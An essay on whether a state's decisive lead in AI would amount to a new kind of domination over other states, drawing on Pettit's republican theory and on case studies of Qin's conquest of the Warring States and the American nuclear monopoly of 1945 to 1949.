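# Decisive AI superiority over other states: a difference of degree or of kind?

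## Tolerable domination and the checks that make it tolerable

Decisive AI superiority is a lead in artificial intelligence large enough for a state to get its way with every other state and keep doing so. Writers on international security mostly have the United States or China in mind, though a bloc of allied states could in principle hold one. No state has such a lead now, and experts disagree about whether any could. Those who think it possible also disagree about what would be wrong with it if the leader meant well.

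One side holds that a state able to overrule every other government whenever it chose would dominate them all, even if it never did so, because their independence would depend on its goodwill. The other side replies that strong states already overrule weaker ones by sanctions, threats and sometimes invasion, and that most people put up with it. On this view, AI would give strong states more of a power they already have, and anyone who can live with American predominance today has no principled ground for rejecting decisive AI superiority.

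Commenters on Matolcsi's *Pause at least after unipolarity* (2026), an essay on when to halt AI development, discussed how closely American dominance resembles a decisive lead in AI. One said that in 2000 the United States had no serious ideological or economic rival and policed the world system. Matolcsi answered that even then Washington would have struggled to stop a Chinese AI programme by force, because China had nuclear weapons and Russia, with a far larger arsenal, might have panicked and used it. He added that the world is much less unipolar 26 years later, whereas he expects the lead from AI to be stronger and more stable, something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. They were arguing about how likely such a world is, not how bad it would be, but none of the obstacles Matolcsi names depended on American goodwill. If such obstacles make present-day domination bearable, a great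 deal depends on whether a decisive lead in AI would weaken them or remove them.

### What domination means

The modern philosophical account of domination owes most to Philip Pettit of Princeton, who revived the Roman republican idea that to be free is to have no master. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview in Persuasion, he retells the Roman story of a slave whose master is kindly and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. Nobody interferes with this slave, but the Romans still thought him unfree because he could act only as his master allowed. Pettit finds the same pattern between peoples. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists resented the declaration even though the tax was gone.

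Pettit's current definition, in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), is that a person suffers domination in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (usually with the same option plus a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent may be a collective one such as a state. Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016) applied the idea to international relations, where a stronger state can send troops, impose sanctions that attach a penalty to an option, or make it hard for a government to gain entry to important forums. Such power comes in degrees. In what Pettit calls the limit case, the stronger party loses nothing by interfering, has no trouble doing so and meets no resistance. A decisive lead in AI would supposedly give its holder something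 close to this power.

In 2010 Frank Lovett, a political theorist in the same tradition, identified three conditions for domination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) sets out. First, the weaker party must depend on the relationship, meaning that it would lose a lot by leaving. A worker who can easily find an equally good job probably does not depend on the employer enough to count. Second, there must be an imbalance of power. Third, the stronger party must hold its power at will, which for Lovett meant that no effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. All three conditions hold for a small country that buys all its gas from one large neighbour, could not defend itself against that neighbour, and has no court to hear its complaints.

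In 2022 Lovett gave up his condition that domination requires an imbalance of power. Andreas Schmidt had persuaded him with the example of two equally fast gunslingers, each able to kill the other at any moment, who seem to dominate each other. Two nuclear-armed rivals look rather similar. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, sets out the opposing view that a credible threat of retaliation checks the other side's power, which can then hardly be called arbitrary. Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, thinks that states cannot secure their freedom through such reciprocal power and concludes that they must work towards a global state. A single leading state has more power than the others on any of these accounts, so Lovett's original three conditions are enough for that case. Whether or not two equally matched rivals dominate each other, the threat of retaliation gives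 each something to lose by attacking.

The obvious objection is that this view makes domination so common that it hardly seems worth complaining about. If the bare capacity to interfere is enough, then any strong neighbour dominates a weak one, any persuasive talker dominates the gullible, and any crowd that might gang up on a person dominates that person. The reply that the present international order is already full of domination rests on the same worry, so Pettit's answers to the objection are relevant to that reply too.

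For Pettit, freedom requires adequate but not absolute security against interference. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. For states, he proposes a straight-talk test: representatives of different peoples should be able to deal frankly with each other, with nobody forced into "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". He admits that the world falls far short of this, so he would not accept its domination as tolerable merely because people have got used to it.

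His other answer distinguishes an existing agent's power to interfere with someone now from the possibility that some agent will one day acquire that power. Only the first is domination. In the case of AI, a state that is ahead, but not decisively, gives other states reason to worry in proportion to how likely its lead is to become decisive. Once the lead is decisive, they have a further complaint, which holds however unlikely the leader is to use its advantage.

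Some philosophers doubt that unused power counts as domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Columbus sailing around the edges of the Americas without ever landing, a case where it is unclear whether Europeans would have dominated anyone. On this view, people object to conquest and plunder, not to the mere power to carry them out. They are partly right, since any sensible account should treat a hegemon that leaves others alone as less bad than one that enslaves them. But if only actual or attempted interference counts, then people who escape it by flattery and avoidance are not dominated. That seems wrong about wives in patriarchal households, and equally wrong about governments that choose their words, votes and trading partners so as not to annoy a stronger state.

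Pettit and Gädeke disagree about who is wronged when one state dominates another. Pettit thinks dominating a state is bad only because the outside control passes through the state to its citizens, who then no longer govern themselves. In his account, the claim against domination belongs to free peoples, whose own state does not dominate them. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, argues that dominating any state, representative or not, dominates its people in their basic power to constitute themselves politically. If she is right, a benevolent state that led in AI could not excuse its position by pointing out that some of the governments beneath it were dictatorships.

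### Hegemony and decisive strategic advantage

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the main terms on which other states deal with it and with one another, as the United States was in 2000. Other states can still refuse its demands, and it still suffers losses in its wars and sometimes backs down. The essay *Will there be an AI hegemon* uses the word in a stronger sense, for a company or government that has grown too rich or too powerful for its rivals to hold back, even if they combine.

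A lead of that stronger sort is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). A reader in KatjaGrace's online reading group for the book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014) rendered his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, connects the term with Bostrom's earlier notion of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, takes a more recent definition from a forthcoming paper by Coates, under which a state has the advantage if it can get the results it wants "across all levers of power" and can keep that position permanently. This definition is explicit about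 time, so a state that could defeat everyone this year but not in five years would not have the advantage.

Bostrom distinguished having the advantage from being willing to use it. pimpale objects that a weapon nobody would ever fire can hardly be decisive, and so adds "plausible political will" to the definition. That addition makes sense for forecasting wars, but Bostrom's definition is better for the question of domination. The case in dispute is the well-meaning leader who would never use its power, and a definition that required the will would exclude that leader.

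Whether such an advantage is possible remains open. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect it. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, each advance will speed up the next, so that even a small lead grows and rivals cannot catch up. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons and defences until it can disable any opponent's forces cheaply and at little risk, and uses that position to stop all competing programmes. The paper also describes a rival school, which expects AI to replace a great deal of human labour without producing any military technology that lets one actor defeat all the others.

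pimpale collects more specific doubts. Weapons need power, materials and physical experiments as well as intelligence; armies absorb new equipment slowly; secrets leak; and if AI improves over months or years instead of hours, several projects may rise together with none far ahead. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that a decisive advantage will be possible, and report that Coates thinks it unlikely. They add that the fear of one can do harm by itself. A government that expected to face such an advantage might start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects the enemy to be too strong later.

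The argument over domination is about what a decisive lead would do to other states if somebody obtained one, so a person can take a side while doubting that anybody will.

### Four checks

Here, a check is anything outside the hegemon's own goodwill that penalizes or prevents abuse of its power. The requirement that checks lie outside its goodwill comes from the republican account. Lovett denied that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all, and Pettit requires checks that come from elsewhere. A hegemon's promise to behave is therefore not a check unless something penalizes breaking it. A hegemon's own courts and voters are harder to classify. They can stop a government, but foreigners do not vote in its elections and rarely have standing before its judges, so the protection foreigners get from them still depends partly on goodwill.

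Coalitions are the check that historians discuss most. When one state grows threatening, others can arm or ally against it, which scholars call balancing. The United States and the Soviet Union did this against Nazi Germany despite their hostility to each other. *Will there be an AI hegemon* attributes the successes and failures of such coalitions to speed. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan did well while they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and lost when their expansion slowed and gave the others time to combine. The author therefore thinks a ten-year transition to superintelligence is much less likely to produce a hegemon than a quick one. All three would-be conquerors failed, so these examples show that coalitions can work but are little evidence of how often they do.

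Lovett's work on groups helps explain why time matters. People who could resist together have no real power if each doubts that the others would join in. They become what he calls a latent team only when they have solved that problem or are about to. States that share only a common fear are still just a possible coalition.

The ability to leave is the check that corresponds to Lovett's condition of dependence. A government that dislikes one great power's terms for loans or weapons can go to another, or do without. The strength of this check depends on how hard it is to leave, because a formal right to leave may be useless. Pettit mentions early factory workers, who were legally free to leave their employers but had nowhere acceptable to go.

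The hegemon's own needs also protect weaker states. A government that wants to fly its bombers from an ally's runway has to keep that ally willing to allow it. The same holds for markets, minerals, intelligence and votes in international bodies. But need protects the weaker party only where it can withhold what is needed. Slave-owners depended on their slaves' labour, but this did not protect the slaves, because they could not refuse. Likewise, a state gains no leverage from owning something the hegemon can simply seize, and owning it may even invite the seizure.

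The last check is the risk of heavy losses in war. An invader may beat a small country's army within weeks and then lose more soldiers and money holding the country than it was worth. The most extreme form of this check is the second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack, which makes attacking a nuclear power close to suicidal. pimpale argues that no advantage counts as decisive unless it defeats this threat, since otherwise retaliation would deter the leader just as it deters nuclear states now.

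International law is not listed as a fifth check because its enforcement between states has to come from states. Lovett's emphasis on rules might be a reason to include it, but Pettit himself expects a just international order to rest on the ability of peoples to organise to police it and to defend their rights alone or in concert. Reputation also depends on what other states can do. Disgrace hurts a hegemon if they can respond by refusing bases, trade or help, and hurts it much less if they have nothing left to refuse.

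The four checks are connected. Exit usually means turning to another great power, which is also the natural centre of a coalition, so eliminating that power would damage both checks at once. A hegemon prefers to bargain for what it needs from a country partly because the country can make occupation expensive. These connections are a reason to doubt that the checks would fail one at a time, with a comfortable interval between failures. They also mean that one robust check, such as nuclear retaliation, may preserve the others.

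### Four marks of a difference in kind

If a lead in AI did erode these checks, the result could be heavier domination of the familiar sort or something new. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher whose views Pettit discusses at length in his 2026 paper, offers some help in telling which. Kolodny thinks that inequalities of power between people are objectionable when nothing tempers them. Tempering factors include the inequality being episodic, limited in scope, or easy to escape. Caste and bondage are the extreme cases, in which all of these factors are missing. Kolodny is writing about individuals and holds that a collective cannot stand above a person in the relevant way, so applying his list to states goes beyond anything he claims. Still, his factors explain rather well why people put up with hegemons. A hegemon's power rises and declines, it reaches into some matters and not others, and other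 powers exist. Kolodny says that with tempering factors present the inequality is "not a bad, or less of a bad", which leaves open whether the factors change it in kind or only in degree.

Four marks would distinguish a lead that had left the familiar sort of domination behind:

- The weaker states can impose no cost that matters to the leader.
- The leader needs nothing from them.
- They have nowhere else to turn.
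- Nobody can undo the position.

The word "matters" is there because the effect of a cost depends on what the leader stands to gain and what it can afford. Patell and Guest make this point to explain why present incentives may not bind a future AI power. If AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that are very large today might look trivial, and a government could easily absorb a penalty that would stop it now. The weaker states might then lose the check even if they kept every means of retaliation they have.

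A hegemon can need other states less and still depend on them. Most hegemons could manage without any particular ally, but they are restrained because they could not manage if they lost all of them. Similarly, a weaker state may have no exit even though other powers still exist, if none of them can supply what the leader supplies or protect it against the leader's displeasure.

Each of the other marks corresponds to a single check, whereas permanence concerns whether lost checks can come back. Patell and Guest remark that adversaries may expect an American advantage to be temporary, and that this would make them easier to reassure, since they would need to trust American restraint only until circumstances changed. Under a lead that nobody could reverse, they would depend on the goodwill of every later government of the leading country.

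A lead that met only two of these four marks would be a worse version of something the world has seen before. Whether a lead that met all four would be different in kind, or only the far end of one scale, is a philosophical dispute that the marks cannot resolve, but they can be used to judge how close a given situation comes to meeting all four. Historical cases can help by showing which checks restrained a dominant state or failed to, how those checks worked, and whether a decisive lead in AI would remove them.

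The record includes Qin's conquest of its rivals in the third century BC, the four years in which only the United States had atomic bombs, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the Greenland dispute of 2026. The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two AI models involves AI directly. The fate of nuclear retaliation and the proposals for restraining an AI leader concern the future. In all of these cases, how a check works deserves more attention than the fact that some check held. For example, a hegemon that needs an ally's engineers may find that AI can do their work, but one that needs the ally's harbour still has to ask for it or take it.

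## Qin's conquest of its rivals, 230 to 221 BC: coalitions that failed

In the middle of the fourth century BC, seven large states (Qin, Qi, Chu, Wei, Han, Zhao and Yan) held most of what is now northern and central China. Each had its own ruler, army and diplomats. By 221 BC Qin had conquered the other six.

Earlier states in the region had been good at preventing any one of them from dominating the others. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) describes the failed attempts. A coalition under Qi stopped Chu in 656 BC, and Jin stopped it again in 632. Wei tried to subdue its neighbours in the 350s and 340s and lost badly when Qi intervened. Qi's own bid ended in 284, when an alliance crushed it, and an observer at the time could reasonably have concluded that coalitions worked.

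### Qin's rise

Qin began as one of the weaker powers, and between 419 and 385 BC it lost much strategic land to Wei. From 356 its rulers rebuilt the state. They replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and extended the government's reach through counties and villages down to individual households. They gave land to every registered man and taxed nearly everything he produced above subsistence. They conscripted the whole male population, rewarding victory with land and servants and punishing desertion with death. Qin took many of these reforms from Wei and other earlier contenders but carried them out more thoroughly.

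Qin's foreign policy also became more aggressive. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC, and 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221. Because it lay on the western edge of the region, marching on distant rivals would have been ruinously expensive, so it seized nearby land piece by piece and used each gain as a base for the next.

### Why the alliances broke

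In the 330s and 320s BC some diplomats began to urge a policy called *hezong*, an alliance of the weaker states against Qin. Qin replied with *lianheng*, dealing with each state separately to keep them from combining. Zhang Yi, a strategist who advised Qin's king, thought *hezong* hopeless because "even blood brothers fight over money".

He was largely right. Qin fought 51 wars of expansion, and its rivals responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or dissolved five of those alliances, and the three that beat it did not do enough damage to stop its rise.

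The coalitions failed partly because of free riding. An alliance that stopped Qin would make every other state safer, including those that had stayed at home, so each had a reason to let others do the fighting. Zhao built an independent cavalry in 307 BC and used it to conquer a smaller neighbour, Zhongshan, and to expand on its northern frontier while Qin took land from others. The six states also expected quicker gains from attacking each other. They fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting another.

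It was also not obvious which state to fear. Qi looked like the leading power from 341 BC, and Qin did not catch up with it until 288. Qin then helped direct the idea of a grand coalition against Qi. The alliance of 284 BC brought down Qi, as a coalition against a leading power is supposed to do, but this removed one of the few states that might have held Qin back. By the time everybody could see that Qin was the main threat, most of the others had lost too much to resist.

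Qin also made offers to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BC it was still weaker than Qi and Chu, which were allies, so its king promised Chu's king 600 *li* of territory (a *li* was about half a kilometre) if he would break with Qi. He did, but Qin gave him only six *li*. Furious, he launched two badly planned campaigns against Qin and lost both, along with 600 *li* of his own land, while Qi stayed out of the war. In 279 Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu without being attacked from behind. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu, then attacked Zhao seventeen years later.

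When offers to governments failed, Qin bribed individuals. Zhao held out for two years until Qin paid high officials at the Zhao court to have their capable commander dismissed, and in 260 BC Zhao suffered a crushing defeat. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general, from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and his king dismissed him. The alliance dissolved, and no effective one followed.

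Worn down by defeats, Han and Wei grew so afraid of Qin that they gave up land without fighting. Han Fei, a philosopher who lived through the last decades of the struggle, thought it ruinous either to submit to Qin or to keep rescuing weak neighbours, because submission lost a state its territory bit by bit and rescues wore out its armies. The losers could not rebuild by copying Qin's reforms, because Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers to prevent a recovery.

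In 236 BC Qin switched to rapid conquest. Li Si, the king's strategist, warned that if Qin continued slowly, the other states might recover and form another alliance. Qin sent bribes along with its armies, and each remaining state fought alone. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

### Small gains and a final loss

Qin expanded in small steps for more than a century, taking individual districts and cities. A court that had lost its western counties still had an army and could send envoys to ask for help. Li Si told the king that the other states already obeyed Qin as if they were its own prefectures, but he also thought they could recover. After 221 there was no Han or Zhao left to recover, because Qin had turned them into actual prefectures. Qin's power grew by degrees, but by the end its rivals had ceased to exist as states.

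That doesn't settle the argument about a well-meaning AI leader, which would presumably leave foreign governments in place. An earlier change matters more for that argument. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that from then on even the combined strength of the other six states could not match it. If so, even perfect cooperation would no longer have been enough, and their survival depended on Qin's choices and mistakes. Hui warns against treating this as arithmetic, since the alliance of 247 still won. She thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that alliance collapsed, though people at the time could hardly have known that they had passed that point.

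Qin's rule was short. Heavy taxes and forced labour drove its subjects to revolt, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC. But the Han dynasty that followed rebuilt a single empire on the administration Qin had left, and the six states Qin had destroyed did not return.

### Why Europe came out differently

Like China before Qin's conquest, Europe between 1495 and 1815 had many rival states, constant war, shifting alliances and several rulers who wanted to dominate the rest, but none of them succeeded. Hui attributes this less to European skill at making alliances than to the weakness of the would-be conquerors. The French kings and the Habsburgs fought with mercenaries, paid for them with unsustainable loans, and raised cash by selling public offices. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, lenders took over future taxes, and officials who had bought their posts pocketed revenue. Such rulers could beat a small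 neighbour but rarely absorb it. They also seldom used Qin's methods of blatant fraud and mass killing against other Europeans, partly because they might need a defeated enemy as an ally in the next war.

Napoleon came closest. Revolutionary France had conscription, direct rule and a national tax system, much as Qin had, and by 1810 it was near to dominating the continent. Hui gives several reasons why it failed:

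- Its reforms were so new that every other government saw the danger, whereas Qin's looked like a more thorough version of what others had already tried.
- The states it conquered had weak administrations, which made them harder to take over and run.
- Britain could borrow cheaply from its own public and used the money to lure away France's allies.
- France depended on those allies. When Napoleon gathered 600,000 men to invade Russia in 1812, allies supplied half the troops and other resources. Qin had raised 600,000 for its invasion of Chu entirely from its own population, although France may have had more people than all the Warring States together.

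Dependence on allies matters most here because it links two of the checks on a hegemon. France needed other states' soldiers, so those states could withhold them. When Prussia and Austria changed sides, their strength moved to the coalition against France. Qin did not need other states' soldiers, so the coalitions against it had no such defectors to gain.

Two cases that differ in so many respects cannot show which of Hui's factors mattered most. She finds none of the rival explanations she considers (geography, weapons and culture) convincing. Qin, for instance, also had to cross mountain ranges and great rivers. Other scholars hold that overexpansion, more than any coalition, defeated Napoleon. Hui replies that anyone aiming at universal domination must eventually attack neutrals and friends too, so what matters is how well the conqueror plans for it. She does not think Europe was bound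 to escape such domination.

### How often balancing works

Two cases are also too few to tell how often coalitions succeed. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth tested a claim made most strongly by the American theorist Kenneth Waltz, that in every age "hegemony leads to balance". Scholars had built the theory on modern Europe, so the editors looked elsewhere for evidence. Specialists wrote eight studies covering Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, Warring States China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Hui wrote the Chinese chapter. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues also published a journal article from the project, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007).

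*The Balance of Power in World History* counts a state as balancing only if it acted to check a potential hegemon of the whole system, so joining the strongest state against a local enemy counts as siding with the strong. Otherwise it reads balance-of-power theory generously, accepting alliances, military build-ups and the copying of a leader's methods as balancing. Even so, the outcome in its cases "over and over again is hegemony". The book ends with a decade-by-decade count of the leading powers in different systems. According to a blog review, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), the book finds overall that balancing played a role only about half the time.

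That figure needs careful reading. No single state controlled the Chinese system for more than four centuries, so a count by decade would classify nearly all of its history as balanced, even though Qin eventually conquered the other six states. The eight cases are also not a random sample. Empires tend to leave better records than conquerors who failed, which may make hegemony look more common than it was. Still, the evidence weighs against the view that coalitions form automatically. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and likewise concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics.

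Motin (2024), however, examined three historical systems, two of them in China, that each had exactly three great powers, and argues that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. This may be because free riding is harder with so few powers, since there is no coalition if either of the two stays out.

Kaufman and colleagues list obstacles to stopping a rising power that closely match Qin's story. Distant states leave resistance to those nearer the danger, and others join the rising power for a share of the gains. Nobody can be sure which state is the real threat, so weakening one contender may help another, as the attack on Qi helped Qin. The same scholars note that new powers from outside the old core, such as Russia and the United States, helped Europe avoid hegemony. They expect hegemony to come more easily where a conqueror can turn each gain into more power. No coalition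 has formed against the United States since 1991, but unlike Qin, it has not been conquering its neighbours.

### Combining against an AI leader

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* explains the fate of past coalitions by speed, and calls the level at which a leader's power sustains itself "escape velocity". Its author expects a fast transition to superintelligence to produce an American hegemon, and expects a transition lasting decades to give China and the middle powers many chances to form a coalition.

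Qin's history is a reason to doubt that a slow rise lets rivals organise in time. Its rivals had 135 years between the first reforms and the final conquest, and they wasted them. Gradual growth gives others time, but it may give them no particular moment at which to act, whereas France's sudden transformation alarmed its neighbours. This suggests that a visible leap in AI could provoke a coalition sooner than a lead that widens a little every month, provided the leap still left time to respond. A hidden lead would be harder to respond to than either. Qin's neighbours could see its armies, but a much better model might run for months inside a data centre before foreign governments understood what it could do. These are inferences from Qin and Napoleon, and nobody has tested them on AI.

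Some of the race is visible, however. The essay proposes watching each country's share of the world's AI computing power. Governments might go further and agree in advance on a share that would trigger a joint response, a step Qin's rivals never took. They would still have to agree on which country to fear, since helping to hold back the United States might put China in the lead, or the other way round.

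The essay does not discuss offers meant to divide rivals, but Qin's deal with Chu suggests how they might work. A leading state could offer each government cheap access to its best models on condition that it stayed out of any rival project, such as middle powers pooling their AI resources. Each government would gain at once by accepting, and would expect little from refusing if it thought the others would accept. The bargain would also be worse than the one Chu thought it was getting, because Chu could have defended the land once it was handed over, while access to a model stays under the supplier's control.

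AI might make some kinds of cooperation easier. The six states could not share soldiers or land without giving them up, but a coalition member with a strong AI model could give its allies copies and keep its own. A lagging state with the computers to run a copy might then catch up faster than Han or Wei could.

A reader's comment on the essay bears on Hui's argument about administration. The commenter suggests that copies of one AI can probably coordinate with each other much better than people can, which would remove a disadvantage that has limited the growth of large organisations. The comment is about AIs from the same company and does not mention states. But if the same holds for governing territory, a leader could run foreign countries without Qin's long preparation or Napoleon's reliance on allies. Such a leader would also already face every state in the world, so no new power could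 arrive from outside, as Russia and the United States did in Europe.

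## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949: a superior weapon without control

Qin took more than a century to outgrow its rivals, but the United States gained its lead in a day, when it tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. No other state had the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The United States was also by far the richest country in the world. Yet during those four years Stalin's government installed communist regimes across Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for controlling atomic energy and cut off the land routes to West Berlin.

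### Few bombs and borrowed runways

The American arsenal was much smaller than most people imagined. The Department of Energy (1993) reported two bombs for 1945 and 13 for 1947. The totals in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* are higher throughout, and more than twice as high for 1947 and 1948. The official figures are probably more accurate, since the department's predecessor built the bombs.

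| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Even these numbers overstate the usable arsenal of the early years. A team of about forty men needed some two days to assemble one bomb, and in 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty aircraft modified to carry them. Hardly anyone outside the programme knew this. Truman did not receive a formal count until April 1947. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces part of a 1949 speech in which Brien McMahon, the senator who had drafted the law on atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Soviet intelligence had spies in the programme and may have known more about the size of the stockpile than most senators did.

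The bombers also had to take off from bases near the target. The B-29 could carry an atomic bomb to a target somewhat less than 2,000 miles away and return. Moscow lies more than 4,000 miles from Maine but only about 1,500 from eastern England. In the summer of 1946 the heads of the American and British air forces therefore agreed to prepare English runways for B-29s. The B-36, which had intercontinental range, began to reach its units in 1948, but in small numbers and with many faults. So for most of the monopoly the United States could not have carried out its main threat without the consent of a weaker ally. Britain gave that consent readily because it feared the Soviet Union far more than the United States, but it could have refused.

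### The Soviet army in Europe

American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. The Soviet Union demobilised too, but it kept a large army in the countries it had occupied. Western planners estimated that it had about 175 divisions, though later historians judged many of them badly under strength. This army let Moscow decide who governed Poland, Hungary and Romania, and the Americans could not reverse the result by threatening to bomb Russian cities. It also in effect held Western Europe hostage, because an attack on the Soviet Union would probably have started an invasion that the Western armies could not stop.

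Before 1949, the Soviet Union could do almost nothing to the American mainland, but it could retaliate without nuclear weapons by taking the allies the United States was trying to protect.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, and no great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to ban and destroy the existing bombs first. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

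*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The two accounts are compatible, and the second fits the order of the plan's steps. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and then trust them to keep their promise to disarm. The Americans did not want to disarm on the basis of a Soviet promise. Neither government could make a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others believe because the side making it could not break it or would suffer for doing so.

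Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which they argue became possible once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. By their account, the monopoly made agreement harder because the weaker side had little reason to accept any arrangement that would keep it weak.

### The Berlin blockade

On 24 June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman's government supplied more than two million people by air rather than leave the city or force a way through with an armed convoy. It also blocked trade with the Soviet zone in retaliation. In July it sent about sixty B-29s to Britain. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, though newspapers took them for atomic bombers. That same month Truman refused to transfer custody of atomic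 bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces.

The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from starting the Berlin blockade. He lifted it on 12 May 1949, having gained nothing, after the airlift had shown that the city could survive the winter. The bomb may help explain why Soviet fighters did not shoot down the transport planes, but doing so would have risked war with the United States even without the bomb, and American officials were just as careful not to fire first.

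### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

On the day the Berlin blockade ended, a committee of six officers, two from each armed service, delivered a secret report on how the planned American atomic offensive would affect the Soviet war effort. The Secretary of Defense had requested the assessment the previous October. The plan, called TROJAN, called for attacking 70 urban areas, mainly with atomic bombs, over about 30 days. At the end of 1948, the United States had fewer than 70 atomic bombs.

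Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, made the generous assumption that every bomb in the plan would reach its target. Another study was examining whether the bombers could get through. They still expected the offensive to cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 per cent, and not permanently. They thought it might kill 2.7 million people and injure 4 million more, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the people. They expected most Soviet citizens to see the bombing as proof of their government's propaganda about foreign powers, and to fight harder.

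The Harmon committee judged that, despite the atomic offensive, Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into selected parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East at the start of a war, and would weaken only later as they ran out of fuel and equipment. The military estimate the committee relied on envisaged that by about the ninetieth day Soviet forces might have overrun Western Europe, Scandinavia, and most of Italy and the Middle East. Its compilers could not allow for atomic attacks because they had not been told how many to expect, or when. They also listed seizing or neutralising the United Kingdom, where the bombers would be based, among the early Soviet aims.

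The committee still called the bomb the only means of doing rapid, serious damage to the Soviet capacity to make war, and thought the advantages of early use would be "transcending". In July the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American services, added some reservations. They expected much heavier damage to certain industries, above all oil, than the committee did, and regarded its forecasts about morale as informed opinion. Neither assessment revived the idea that bombing alone would win the war. The officers had also been quarrelling about money, and the Army and Navy had reasons to doubt a strategy that favoured the Air Force, but an Air Force general chaired the committee and signed its conclusions.

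### Why Washington held back

Historians have given several reasons for American restraint. A shortage of bombs explains much of it up to 1947, when the United States had 13, but much less by 1949, when it had 170. By then the Harmon committee had found that even a fully successful atomic offensive would leave a long war to fight. Fear of that war, during much of which Western Europe would be occupied, better explains the restraint of the later years.

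Americans were also tired of fighting. Soldiers overseas demonstrated in early 1946 to be sent home, and Congress was reluctant to approve another huge military budget. A postwar commission on air policy recommended a much larger air force, which would raise military spending from $10.9 billion to an estimated $18 billion by 1952. Time magazine observed that even this force would not be large enough to win a war outright.

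The moral objection was real but harder to measure. In July 1948 Truman told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. But a few weeks later he told his advisers that he would use it if he had to. His scruples probably made him less willing to use the bomb but did not rule it out. They were never severely tested, because nobody could offer him a quick and easy victory. A state that led in AI might be able to win quickly and easily, and then the consciences of its leaders and voters would have to provide all the restraint that the difficulty and danger of war provided in the 1940s.

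Some people thought the United States should use its monopoly before it ended. Leslie Groves, the general who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control. Their case had some force, because if war was coming anyway, the Americans would lose far less by fighting before the Soviet Union had bombs. But that war never came, and starting one to prevent it would have killed millions of people. The United States would also have had to do the same to every other hostile country that started a nuclear weapons programme.

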